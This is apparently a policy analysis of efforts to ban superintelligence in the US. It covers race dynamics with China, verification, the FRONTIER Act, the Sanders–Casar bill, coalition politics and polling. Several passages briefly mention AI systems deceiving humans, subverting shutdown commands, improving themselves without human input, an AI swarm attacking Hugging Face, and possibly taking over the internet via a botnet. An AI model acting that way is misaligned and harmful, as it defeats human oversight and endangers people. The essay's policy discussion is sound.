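The most common objection is that China would keep developing superintelligence if America stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct".

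Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed his proposal to slow down in September 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

The objection is strongest against a ban that binds only American companies. But the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. Like Bannon's argument about chips, this argument holds only while Chinese developers depend on American technology.

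Roussel and colleagues argue that each state might stop out of self-interest. Two of the researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. In their model, two rival states each decide whether to race or to pause for safety. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state and, in a winner-takes-all race, losing safely is worth 0. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control, in which case both states suffer a loss of C, measured relative to the value of winning. There is no such risk if the winner paused.

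Suppose the two states are evenly matched and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. By the paper's formulas, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is how bad losing control is relative to how good winning is. If both pause, its expected payoff is 0.5. So neither state gains by breaking a joint pause if C is above about 1.6.

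But a state that pauses while its rival races has an 18% chance of winning, so it would pause alone only if C were above about 8.9. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race otherwise. A state that has fallen behind will join a pause only at a higher C, because racing is its best hope of catching up. So if America leads, China would be harder to persuade.

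The main assumption is that losing control would be so bad for both states, compared with the value of the prize, that each would rather give up its chance of seizing the prize first. Their leaders must also believe this. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023 as evidence that this belief is growing, though they concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium. Trump's dismissal of the warnings as a hoax is evidence against their view.

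The model also assumes that pausing removes all of the danger and that a state that pauses can still win later. It therefore describes a temporary halt and gives no reason to think a state would accept a permanent ban. Still, it is a good counterargument to the claim that stopping could never be in a country's interest.

### Verification

Leaders who wanted to stop would still need to know that their rival had stopped too. Amodei raises this problem when he proposes coordinating with authoritarian governments.

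Inspectors would have the best chance with hardware, because training the most powerful models takes large data centers full of specialized chips. But the United States has struggled to track even the chips its own companies design. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes how Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. Until the department issued a new rule on November 16, a loophole also let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries.

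This record is weaker evidence against verification than it seems, since the same department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. A government that lets a rival buy that many chips isn't trying very hard to limit what the rival can build. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, and a treaty could require the same of everyone. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that there are many precedents for effort on the scale required.

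Software would be harder to check. A laboratory could find a better training method without buying any chips, and an inspector would have to work inside the laboratory to notice. A ban would need inspectors with that access in both countries, and neither country has agreed to admit the other's inspectors.

### A definition for the law

A ban also has to define what it prohibits clearly enough for courts to apply it. Dean Ball objected to the Statement partly because nobody had done this, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that superintelligence has no agreed definition.

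Lawmakers who want to regulate advanced AI have written bills that don't depend on the word "superintelligence." In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that defines catastrophic risk by the damage a model could do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill covers foreseeable risks that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also sets a threshold for computing power. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), it covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations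 to train, and officials could adjust that number.

Neither definition would work for a ban without changes. A ban at 10²⁶ operations would presumably cover models that companies already sell, while a developer with a better method might build something far more dangerous with fewer operations. The definition of catastrophic risk depends on somebody foreseeing the harm. A law might be able to define superintelligence if Congress combined several tests and let an agency update them, but any workable definition would forbid some harmless systems or allow some dangerous ones.

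Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, doubts that Congress should write such rules. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* quotes him calling Congress "obviously less qualified" than the people developing AI. He is probably right about the technical details, but legislators usually leave those to an agency. The companies' expertise didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that, the same week, ten House members from both parties wrote that the country could not rely on "clearly risky testing protocols" and on companies choosing which incidents to report.

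### Insiders who want to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for a way to slow AI development. The signatories include Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

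In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that could slow automated AI development at all the leading companies together. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this is a request to prepare for later coordination, not to slow down now. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. A company in that position loses nothing by asking the government to restrain everyone at once.

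Amodei went further in his September essay. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with access much like an employee's, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.
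- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

An Anthropic co-founder wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training" and that any slowdown must not let China overtake America and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

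His essay contains a serious argument against stopping too early. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. By the same reasoning, a ban could prevent researchers from ever seeing the systems they need to understand.

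But Amodei also calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. If so, researchers could spend years on them before they needed anything stronger. He expects even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The coalition would keep the ban, with no set end date, until scientists and the public were satisfied.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but disagrees that the companies in it should set the pace. He points out that Anthropic is winning, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and has told investors of a possible $30 trillion market. His argument favors public regulation over voluntary promises, but it doesn't require a ban.

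### The FRONTIER Act and the House caucus

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers of the most powerful models would have to publish plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents. The largest developers would also have to hire independent auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the Secretary intervened, a company that followed the rules could keep building stronger models, including superintelligence.

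Preemption caused most of the early opposition. For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, defended it as a way to avoid falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, replied that tying the hands of states was "not acceptable".

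Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan spent November rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterms, so she may need fewer Republican votes in the House.

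On November 19, Representatives George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to promote AI safety bills and have experts brief Congress after serious incidents. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among the 26 founding members, which is notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Moran, a co-chair, is also a Republican.

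Representative George Whitesides complained in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) that people in Washington too often frame the debate as a false choice between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether". He is right that the choice is false, but the coalition has never asked for a ban on all AI. Greg Casar, who is sponsoring the bill to ban superintelligence, joined the caucus, as did Yassamin Ansari, who has called for such a ban.

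### A substitute for a ban, or a first step

These proposals could draw moderate members away from the coalition. Its unions and churches have mostly asked for rules on how people use AI, and a law requiring audits and incident reports would let legislators tell these groups that Congress had acted. Anton Leicht predicted that politicians would satisfy the public in this way without dealing with superintelligence. Congress might then need another crisis before it returned to the subject. The new auditors would also have a financial interest in continued AI development.

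On the other hand, a government can't enforce a ban unless it knows who is training powerful models and has inspectors who understand them. The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's evaluators would provide some of that information and expertise. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with domestic regulation and then expanding it into international coordination. Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville professor known for arguing that nobody could control a superintelligence, called the FRONTIER Act a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). Casar and Ansari evidently think they can support both the caucus and a ban.

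A federal law that overrode stronger state laws and gave nobody the power to halt a dangerous training run could leave supporters of a ban worse off than no law. Trahan's version would be easier to build on, because states could still go further and auditors would watch for AI that improves itself, which safety advocates especially fear. A power to suspend dangerous models would also help, but only if the official who held it recognized the danger in time and was willing to act. A president who thought the danger was a hoax would be unlikely to appoint such an official.

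### A common enemy and cheap signatures

Even someone who favors a ban might doubt that this alliance can deliver one. Its members all oppose the leading AI companies, but they have no common program. Bannon wants Chinese nationals out of American laboratories, Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company, and Johnnie Moore wants to protect what he sees as God's design for human beings.

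A blocking coalition, an alliance that agrees only on stopping something, can be very effective against a bill because each member can vote no for a different reason. A ban on superintelligence would also stop something, but Congress would have to pass it, and a majority would have to vote for the same definition, enforcement agency and penalties. The Business Times' *Why Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are agreeing on AI* notes that the debate over AI no longer divides neatly by party, yet legislation remains stuck.

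Most people also give up very little by signing a statement. The researchers who signed while working in the industry may have risked their careers, but a broadcaster or a union leader risked almost nothing. By this measure, Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is a stronger commitment than most signatures on the Statement, although Anthropic could withdraw it. Holding to the demand would require a real sacrifice from the coalition's members if Congress offered unions job protections, or family groups strict rules on chatbots, in a bill that left out superintelligence.

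## Whether the allies could agree on a law

The coalition's leaders proposed rival remedies at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on September 15, 2026. Scripps News listed two Republicans among the speakers, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Representative Chip Roy of Texas. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, also spoke, as did Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union and Archbishop Salvatore Cordileone. Two parents whose children had killed themselves described the children's harmful conversations with chatbots.

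In his own speech, Bannon praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk", Shepard and Birnbaum reported, but disagreed with him about what the government should do. Sanders asked Congress for a permanent ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause on advanced AI, and wanted Trump to negotiate with China. Bannon wanted Trump to cut China off and then regulate American companies, without waiting for Congress.

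### A treaty with China or a quarantine

Sanders called on Trump to agree on a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. On the same day, according to Curi, Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party. He meant stopping legal chip sales, chip smuggling and technology theft.

In principle a president could do both by withholding chips until Beijing admitted inspectors, then resuming sales as a reward. But Bannon hasn't offered China any way to end the quarantine. Without one, China would have little reason to accept inspectors and a strong reason to make its own chips, which foreign governments would find harder to count. A treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so some Republicans would have to vote for it.

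Restrictions on chips are easier to agree on. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, which would require licenses to export certain chips, has sponsors including Republicans Jim Banks and Tom Cotton and Democrat Elizabeth Warren. A license requirement is much weaker than a quarantine, because officials can grant licenses. Still, senators can vote for the same controls whether they want to beat China or bargain with it.

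The dispute over China also doesn't divide neatly into left and right. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

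### Congress or the president

Bannon told the Assembly, "This is not legislation; this has to be executive action." He expected a law to be "enormously complicated and take a while". He was right that Congress would be slow. The House was about to leave Washington until after the midterms, and that same day Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out any moratorium on AI development because "we will lose the race".

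Acting alone, a president can do part of what Bannon wants. He can tighten export controls under existing law, and he can set safety conditions for companies that sell AI to the government. But he can't create new crimes or a cabinet department by executive order, and his successor can revoke whatever he orders. Executive action could therefore deliver most of Bannon's quarantine, but not a lasting ban with prison terms.

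Trump has shown no interest in ordering restrictions on American companies. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Bannon and his allies had asked him in May for something very close to such licensing. On October 4 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, mainly to keep America in the lead. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that he had promised in September not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and to catch wrongdoing through the existing courts.

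Sanders's route has the same obstacle, since Trump could veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Sanders would have to persuade either Trump, as Bannon must, or a large share of the Republicans in Congress.

Trump's choice of words makes agreeing on a law harder. On September 29 he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Only Congress could adopt that definition, and a bill can define its own terms. But in Trump's usage, a Republican who voted to ban superintelligence would be voting to ban all AI.

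### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

When Sanders announced his bill on September 3, he became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders, an independent, introduced it in the Senate on September 23 as S. 5493, and Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The Standard names another Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, among the original sponsors. Both versions went to committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill and could change it first.

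Sanders and Casar have already changed how they describe superintelligence, the central term in their bill. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their September 23 press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover a less general system if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

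The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" could affect whether the ban applies to products that companies already sell. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people across most tasks. If he was right, the September 3 wording would probably have made Astra illegal, whereas the later wording would allow a model that equals people but doesn't exceed them.

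The later wording is still ambiguous, because "human" performance could mean an average person's or the best expert's. A model that beats the average person at law, translation, medicine and programming may do worse than a specialist in each. If the average person is the standard, some current models might already be close to the threshold. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this problem by referring to all humans, so its signers have not necessarily agreed to a ban as broad as this one.

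The bill also prohibits what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Casar told reporters the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more advanced versions of itself without human input.

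A court could apply a list of abilities more easily than a comparison with human intelligence, but the law would have to define the limits of each ability. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, and a system that understands viruses well enough to help make a vaccine may also know enough to help make a weapon. Companies could also design around a narrow list. After Congress banned assault weapons in 1994, partly by listing features, gun makers removed some of those features and sold very similar rifles.

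The bill would immediately pause work on AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication). A data center with 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher.

The Standard reports that during the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. A company could presumably keep selling Astra but not improve it. Taken literally, the rule would stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw, so the bill needs an exception for such repairs.

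Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That would give the president a lot of control over how long the pause lasts. A president who disliked the pause could quickly fill the department with people who would write lenient rules, and one who liked it could leave posts empty.

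After the pause, every company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The secretary would adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year. The department would also monitor advanced systems for dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

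**Penalties.** People who recklessly broke certain provisions, usually by knowingly taking a serious risk, could go to prison for up to 20 years. Bernie Sanders's Senate office compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other violations could bring a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or revoking its right to operate. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, pointed out that Sanders's office hadn't explained how that would work or what would happen to a company's assets.

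The bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, using international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. The domestic pause would start whether or not those agreements were in place, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to this.

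The bill has supporters beyond the left. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Steinhauser praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, saying his group preferred "a more measured approach".

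### A permanent ban or a conditional one

The Statement and the Declaration would both allow superintelligence if scientists agreed that it could be safe and the public wanted it. The March draft of Sanders's data center bill quotes the Statement's conditional prohibition approvingly (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), but six months later he proposed a ban with no such conditions.

This should suit Johnnie Moore, who called superintelligent machines unnecessary as well as dangerous, but it could trouble Yoshua Bengio, who has written about advancing safely toward superintelligence.

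In practice, a permanent ban would differ from a conditional one mainly in who could end it. No Congress can stop a later Congress from repealing a law, so even a permanent ban would last only until legislators voted to end it. A conditional ban might instead end when an agency announced that scientists and the public were satisfied.

A law could therefore prohibit superintelligence without an end date or any statement about whether the ban should be permanent. Bengio could expect Congress to repeal it once researchers had solved the safety problem, and Moore could hope that Congress never would. But scientific agreement would no longer be a legal requirement for lifting the ban, so a Congress that feared losing to China could lift it while most scientists still thought superintelligence was dangerous.

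### Agreement without shared reasons

In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of arrangement an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept the same decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species out of a duty to nature, another because it keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine. All three can support the same protection without giving up a deeply held belief.

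Sunstein also described agreements in which people share an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone supports equality, for instance, but people disagree about whether it permits affirmative action. The Statement on Superintelligence combines both kinds of agreement, because its signatories have different reasons for wanting a prohibition and different ideas of what superintelligence is.

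People can sign the same petition for different reasons, and they can support the same law for different reasons too, as long as each prefers the finished text to no law. Many of the law's details don't depend on those reasons. For example, a pastor and a safety researcher could agree on whether the prison sentence should be 10 or 20 years without discussing God or extinction.

The allies disagree when a detail depends on the law's purpose. Suppose a company builds a system that can do every office job but runs on sealed computers it can't leave. Someone who wants to protect workers would ban it. A safety advocate might allow it if the seal were reliable, though many doubt that any seal would be. The law's definition has to include this system or leave it out, and the drafters can't choose without deciding whose concern comes first.

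Sanders and Casar partly avoid the choice by defining superintelligence as AI that meets either of two tests. One is based on human performance and addresses the fear that AI will replace workers, and the other is based on disempowering humanity and addresses the fear of extinction. Allowing either test satisfies more allies, but it also broadens the ban and gives opponents more to attack.

Congress could also write a vague definition and let the new department fill in the details. That often works for ordinary regulation, but it's risky in a criminal law, because American courts can strike one down if it doesn't make clear what it forbids. By threatening engineers with 20 years in prison, the sponsors have made it harder to leave the definition open.

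### Five provisions and four allies

Some groups back the whole bill, including Food & Water Watch, a progressive environmental group whose petition *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* urges legislators to pass it. The other allies have said much less about the bill's details, but their published positions suggest how they might respond. The table covers one prominent ally from each of four groups, none of whom speaks for everyone in that group. An asterisk marks an inference.

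| Provision | ControlAI | Johnnie Moore | Steve Bannon | American Federation of Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence with no end date | Accept | Accept* | Accept* | Accept* |
| Pause on systems above 10²⁵ operations | Ignore* | Reject* | Reject* | Ignore* |
| Federal approval before release | Accept* | Accept* | Accept | Accept* |
| International ban that includes China | Accept | Ignore* | Reject* | Ignore* |
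| Stricter controls on chips for China | Ignore* | Accept* | Accept | Ignore* |

The answers on the ban are fairly certain. ControlAI campaigns for a ban and consulted on this bill. Moore, Bannon and the teachers' union endorsed a conditional ban, and none of them has asked for an official with the power to lift it. Their support for federal approval is less certain. Bannon asked Trump for it in May, but the other three have only endorsed the Declaration, which calls for safety tests and independent review in some cases.

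The pause is the provision most likely to drive allies away. Moore's 2025 letter to Trump said its signatories did not want the AI revolution to slow down. NPR reported that Bannon didn't want to halt American AI development. But he told the Assembly "we need time", so he might accept a pause once China was cut off. The draft ControlAI has shown to congressional offices would let other AI development continue. PauseAI, which is also in the coalition, would presumably disagree with that.

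On China, ControlAI is the clearest supporter of an international ban. It plans a coalition of states and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Bannon hasn't explicitly rejected a treaty, but he seems unlikely to support one with China, whose government he wants to quarantine. Moore probably favors chip controls, since he said in his letter that he wanted America to win the race.

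The version that keeps the most allies would therefore ban superintelligence with no end date, require approval before release and restrict chip exports to China. The main thing it would leave out is the pause. It could keep the bill's existing international language, which makes agreements a goal but doesn't require a treaty with Beijing. Bannon might still object to that goal, but he could point to the export controls in the same clause.

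Dropping it would be a serious loss, because companies could keep training stronger models while the government was still hiring inspectors, and one of those models might cross the line before anyone could notice. Sanders would probably resist as well, since he has already called the companies' promises to slow down "a start, but it's not enough".

A narrower ban, covering only AI designed to improve itself without human involvement, could replace part of the pause. ControlAI, Moore, Bannon and the teachers' union have all endorsed the Declaration, which rules out such AI. Congress could enforce the ban at once and let ordinary training continue. It would address the kind of development Casar singled out, but it wouldn't stop a company whose engineers reached superintelligence by training ever larger models themselves.

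Even this version goes further than what the Republicans closest to the coalition have proposed. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would set up a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Congress Docket reports that the program would also help Congress evaluate the risks of superintelligence. A bill summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn describes a similar program.

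S. 2938 would require officials to prepare options for "preventing or managing" the development of superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, but it wouldn't ban it. The bill's text, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, lists nationalization as one option. Sanders also wants public control of AI companies, so he and Hawley could find common ground there, although a government that took over a superintelligence project might decide to finish it.

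## What polls show about Republicans and Democrats

Republicans in Congress would find it easier to vote for these bills if their voters supported them. Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most Republican voters think AI is moving too fast and want more regulation, though a larger share of Democrats do. Trump's voters are almost evenly split over a pause. It is much harder to tell how the parties differ on banning superintelligence, because pollsters who asked about a ban by itself have mostly published only overall results.

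### Pace, regulation, a pause and a ban

Headlines often merge four different opinions: that AI is moving too fast, that the government should regulate it, that companies should pause development, and that the law should ban superintelligence.

The complaint that AI is developing too fast is the easiest to agree with, since agreeing doesn't require supporting any policy. Majorities of both parties agreed with it in a July 2026 YouGov poll and again in a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, summarized in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). But the complaint may have nothing to do with superintelligence. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks.

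More than half of Republicans also want more regulation. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) described the parties as "of one mind" on strict regulation in April 2025, although Democrats were 12 points more likely to favor it. They found no significant effect of party after controlling for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties, and the result doesn't mean that the average Republican and the average Democrat agree.

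Later polls found wider gaps. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked in February and March whether there was too little regulation, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say yes. An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found a 26-point gap on a similar question, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In Georgia, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) found a 21-point gap when it asked likely voters whether the government should do more or companies should regulate themselves.

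The best figures on a pause come from a poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 44% of Trump's 2024 voters wanted to pause AI development and 40% wanted it to continue. Kamala Harris's voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%. A candidate's voters are not quite the same people as a party's supporters, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the others.

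The Future of Life Institute has published the most polling on a ban. Transformer reported that in the institute's October 2025 poll, 30% of adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% wanted developers to wait until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. In the institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69% of likely voters agreed with the Declaration's conditional prohibition and 9% disagreed. The institute says its findings cut across party lines, but its summary gives no party figures for this item. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters in a study by the firm Bryson Gillette opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

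Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked voters about the Sanders–Casar bill as a whole. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Because the poll asked about both measures together, it doesn't show what Republicans think of either one alone.

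In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September poll, most Americans preferred slowing AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. A ban on superintelligence is compatible with that view, but opponents could weaken support for the ban by making it sound like a ban on all AI.

The table shortens the questions. Figures are percentages.

| Answer | Poll and dates | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
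|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | The Economist/YouGov, July 25–27, 2026 | Adults | 68 | 56 | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, Sept. 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | 76 | 54 | Labow |
| Government should strictly regulate AI | UMass Amherst, April 2025 | Adults | 66 | 54 | Eichen and colleagues |
| There is too little regulation | Annenberg, Feb. 17–March 20, 2026 | 1,330 adults | 77 | 53 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
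| Government should do more, rather than companies regulating themselves | University of Georgia for the newspaper, Oct. 7–15, 2026 | 1,000 likely Georgia voters | 82 | 61 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, Oct. 9–13, 2026 | 2,545 adults | 80 | 54 | The Pulse of NH |
| Pause AI development | Public First for Politico, Sept. 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | 58 (Harris voters) | 44 (Trump voters) | The Blaze |
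| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Data for Progress, Sept. 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | 72 | 63 | Common Dreams |
| Never develop superhuman AI, or only once it is safe | Future of Life Institute, Oct. 2025 | Adults | 64 overall | 64 overall | Transformer |
| Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe and the public supports it | Future of Life Institute, Feb. 19–20, 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | 69 overall | 69 overall | Future of Life Institute |

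### How wording changes the answers

Data for Progress found 68% support for a pause combined with a ban, but a week later Public First found only 48% support for a pause alone. The combination should be less popular than the pause, because anyone who supports both measures also supports the pause.

Undecided people probably explain much of the difference. In Public First's poll, 22% said they didn't know, while 7% of Data for Progress's respondents neither supported nor opposed the bill. Leaving the undecided out of Public First's results raises support for a pause from 48% to 61% overall, and from 44% to 52% among Trump voters. So a pollster could report that Trump voters are split over a pause or that most of them want one, depending on whether the poll let people say they didn't know. The rest of the difference may come from how Data for Progress described the bill, or from the fact that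 it interviewed only likely voters.

The same thing happens with questions about pace. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in March that 57% thought AI was moving too fast and 15% were not sure. AP-NORC found that 64% thought so, with almost nobody undecided. Excluding undecided respondents, Blue Rose's figure would be 67%, so the two polls roughly agree.

People are especially unsure about policies they have never had to consider. In a spring poll by YouGov (2026), 11% were unsure whether AI needed more or less regulation, but 30% were unsure whether the federal government should block state AI laws. Most voters have probably thought no more about banning superintelligence than about blocking state AI laws. In the Future of Life Institute's February poll, 22% neither agreed nor disagreed with a ban.

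That poll asked people whether they agreed with principles from the Declaration. Some respondents will agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Between 69% and 85% of voters agreed with each of about 20 principles, and the prohibition on superintelligence ranked last. It was still popular, but its ranking suggests that voters are harder to persuade of it than of the Declaration's demands for off-switches or honest claims about what AI can do.

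The institute also asked voters to choose between two visions of AI's future. In the first, humans stayed in charge, children and privacy had strong protection, and companies were accountable for harm. In the second, progress was fast, there were no heavy rules, and safety came mainly from engineering and real-world testing. Trump voters chose the first by 73% to 14%. But a voter who cared only about protecting children had to accept the whole package. The institute also published the poll to promote the Declaration, so it had an interest in making the first vision attractive.

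The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, offered voters a choice between "guardrails" and no regulation. In its *New Polling*, guardrails won by 81% to 6% in states with competitive Senate races. The question was loaded, because people who were content with the current rules had no obvious answer to give. But the demand for regulation doesn't depend on that wording. When YouGov's spring poll included a no-change option, 75% still wanted more regulation, while 9% wanted no change and 4% wanted less.

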